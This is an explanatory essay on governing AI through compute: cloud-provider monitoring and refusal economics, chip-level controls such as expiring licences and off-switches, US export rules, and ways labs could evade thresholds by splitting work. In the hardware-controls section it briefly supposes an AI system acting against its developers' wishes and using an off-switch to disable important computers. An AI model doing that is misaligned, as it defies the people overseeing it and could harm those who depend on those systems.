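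Software that looks for training runs can also flag many other jobs by mistake. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy in research tests. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are unreported training runs, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags will be false. The provider would therefore have to ask customers for an explanation before cutting them off.

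A cloud provider's decision is easiest if a regulator has already made the difficult judgement, because the provider then only has to check for a licence, or for proof that the lab has told the government about its training run. The provider could instead write safety conditions into its terms of service and judge for itself whether a lab had met them. Sastry and colleagues advise against leaving such decisions to cloud providers, which have a financial incentive to approve too many customers.

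Cloud providers also need to be checked. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that they report each customer's total computing twice a year to the US government or to accredited auditors, with billing records as evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and a registry of chip sales. They also warn that a cloud provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to help it file false reports. Amazon and Google, as large shareholders in Anthropic, would have this incentive if a rule relied on them to report Anthropic's violations. Google would also have to report on its own lab. Their proposed remedies, in Heim and colleagues' paper, include protection for whistleblowers, more outside scrutiny and, in the longer term, rules to keep cloud providers and labs sufficiently independent of each other.

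### The cost of refusing a customer

Suppose a cloud company would earn a profit of 10 from a lab that has skipped a safety test. If the company refuses the lab's business and a rival rents the lab the same number of chips, the company loses that profit, but the lab still trains the same model and the public is no safer.

A refusal does some good if the lab can't replace all the computing. Suppose the model would cause expected harm of 40, and the harm falls in proportion to the computing that the lab loses. If the lab can replace a fraction r of that computing, refusing prevents harm of

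40 × (1 − r).

When r is 0.9, the cloud provider gives up 10 to prevent harm of 4. During a shortage, r might be 0.5, and refusing would prevent harm of 20. Society would be better off by 10, but the provider would still bear the whole cost while other people received most of the benefit.

A cloud provider can lose less money by threatening to refuse service than by refusing it. If the provider makes service conditional on a safety test, and the test would cost the lab less than moving to another cloud, the lab will run the test and the provider will keep its customer and its profit. If moving would cost less than the test, the lab will leave, so the provider can only impose conditions that cost the lab no more than moving. A lab that already runs its models on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, can move more cheaply than most.

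If every cloud insisted on the test, the lab could not avoid it by switching clouds. But each cloud could gain 10 by serving the lab without the test, and an agreement between competing clouds to refuse a customer could violate antitrust law. A law requiring clouds to insist on the test could solve both problems if the penalty were large enough. If inspectors caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 40 for a cloud to expect a loss from violating the law.

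### Lithography and manufacturing are powerful but blunt

A supplier with no substitutes doesn't have to worry about losing orders to rivals. But the companies that are hardest to replace are also the furthest in the supply chain from the AI models.

| Supplier | Buyer's alternatives | What the supplier can readily observe | What a refusal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | None for extreme ultraviolet machines | Which chipmaker has bought each machine | Limit a chipmaker's expansion, which affects all its customers |
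| TSMC | Samsung and Intel, after a long delay | A chip's design and the company that ordered it | Cut off a designer and everyone who buys its chips |
| Nvidia | AMD, Google and Amazon | Direct buyers and, in some cases, a chip's location | Stop new sales to one buyer, who may find the chips elsewhere |
| A cloud company | Several other clouds | The customer's identity, chips, hours and electricity use | Cut off one lab almost at once |

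ASML could not use its position against one careless lab without also hurting careful labs that buy chips from the same factories. The careless lab would also not feel the effect for a long time, because its existing chips would keep working and the factories would keep using the machines they already had. A cloud provider can act against one lab within hours, but the lab may soon find another provider.

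Someone else could certify the customers instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a frontier AI regulation scheme. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar "club" of countries, in which a country could import advanced chips only if it properly supervised its cloud providers. A chip company would then need to check only whether the buyer was in good standing, because governments would supervise the cloud providers, which would monitor the labs.

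Such a scheme depends on each of these organisations doing its part. If cloud providers report 90% of violations, regulators act on 90% of the reports and chip companies obey 90% of the resulting orders, about 73% of violations lead to a refusal (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Withholding chips from a whole country would also punish labs that had done nothing wrong, and the threat would stop working if another country learned to make equally good chips.

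### Controls built into chips

Regulators could also put the restriction into the chip itself, so that it applies whichever cloud owns the chip. Sastry and colleagues describe three designs:

- A networking limit lets a chip exchange data freely with an approved group of chips but only slowly with others. The owner can't combine many small groups into a cluster that trains a leading model efficiently.
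- An expiring licence sits in a small separate processor on the chip. A regulator renews it at intervals, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence runs out.
- With multiparty control, a chip starts a job only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, have signed it with secret keys. Some nuclear weapons have locks that similarly need more than one person to open them.

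Later papers describe some of the engineering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that could, for example, limit the total computing used to train a model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, so that an attacker could not get around the off-switch by disabling just one. But according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), most mechanisms for enforcing rules, as opposed to monitoring chips, are still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

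If its chips needed licences, Nvidia would build the control and perhaps handle renewals, while a regulator decided which labs qualified. Nvidia would not have to know what a lab was doing, but the regulator would need information about the labs from cloud providers, auditors or the labs themselves. Outsiders would also have to examine the chip's design, its manufacture and the handling of its secret keys before they could trust the control.

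Critics object to the control itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a mechanism for inspecting the work on a chip would be a security weakness required by law, and at worst a way for the government to watch everything the chip did. In 2025, Nvidia made much the same complaint about backdoors and off switches. Sastry and colleagues accept that an attacker, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use an off switch to disable important computers. They would consider an off switch only where the possible harm from AI is extremely high. Requiring several parties to agree makes it harder for one of them to abuse the control, but it also lets any of them block a harmless project.

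Another problem is that existing chips would keep running for years with few or no such controls, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. Suppose every new chip had a control from today, the world's AI computing power doubled each year and nobody retired an old chip. After three years, uncontrolled chips would provide only an eighth of the total. But that eighth would equal all of today's AI computing power, which is enough to train today's most advanced models.

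### Conditions in law and in contracts

The US government already makes some chip sales conditional on how the buyer behaves. Under the January 2026 rule on exports to China, a buyer must use "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, according to the text in the Federal Register. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment to confirm what the chips can do. The seller therefore has to consider who its buyer's customers are, as a safety condition would also require.

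In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a remote-access rule that adds more checks of this kind. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a government measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

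These conditions depend on a customer's nationality and ownership, not the safety of its models. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to protect national security and stop companies from getting round existing export limits. An American lab that had never tested a model for dangerous abilities could rent as many chips as before. The AI Diffusion Rule came a little closer to a safety condition, since it would have favoured buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations", as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised them. The government withdrew that rule before it took effect. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order, which told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

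A private agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic may include such a condition. In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to rent a data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that the company reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

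Musk's condition has the weaknesses that Sastry and colleagues hoped to avoid by having regulators decide. SpaceX has no obvious way to observe most of the harm a model might do, and Musk named no outside body to check his judgement. SpaceX also develops Grok, a competitor to Claude. Refusing to serve Anthropic would cost SpaceX rent but might set back a rival, so it could be tempted to refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. It may also be able to end the lease without citing safety. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that the lease lasts 180 days, with 90 days' notice of cancellation after that, which would let SpaceX take back the chips if it needed them to train Grok.

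### Concentrated power, privacy, evasion and efficiency

Moving the decision from companies to governments would reduce the conflict of interest, but officials could use control over computing to punish critics or protect favoured firms. Sastry and colleagues recommend writing limits into law, allowing appeals to the courts and publishing regular reports. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that these protections would matter, because the government would have had much more leverage if it could also have switched off the company's chips.

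Privacy is a smaller problem for training than for running models. Few customers train leading models, and they are companies, which data protection laws generally protect less than individuals. Sastry and colleagues estimate that chips for AI data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to those chips would not affect ordinary computing. Running a model involves huge numbers of small requests, often from other software, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that monitoring them intrudes much more directly on users. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests keeping and inspecting records only when a precise automatic filter detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. This approach would still not cover people who download a model and run it on their own machines.

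A lab could evade a threshold by dividing its work. If a training run needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the lab could buy less than 10²⁶ from each of four clouds, and none of them would have to report it. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a lab would need more than ten clouds with enough chips, and dividing the work would slow the lab down. This argument is weaker if the threshold falls far behind the leading models, because most of the lab's ordinary orders would then exceed it and a cloud could no longer pick out the important ones.

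The November rule adds up computing across linked data centres, but a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay below its threshold. Cloud providers could pool their records to find customers who split their work this way, though they would have to protect business secrets and comply with antitrust law. A lab that owns its data centres has no outside cloud provider to report it, so Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to computing that a company supplies to itself, with direct inspections if necessary. They also consider international agreement essential, because a lab could move its work abroad.

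More efficient training weakens any threshold over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a sixteenth of that in four years. Renting the computing would cost about $6 million instead of $100 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models would still need enormous amounts of computing. Amodei made a similar argument about export controls.

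That reply works if the main danger always comes from the most capable models, but not if an ability is dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, because more and more people could afford to build a model with that ability. Some specialised models already need little computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the executive order's main threshold. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest using the most powerful models, while governments can still control the computing behind them, to develop defences against smaller models that nobody can control this way.
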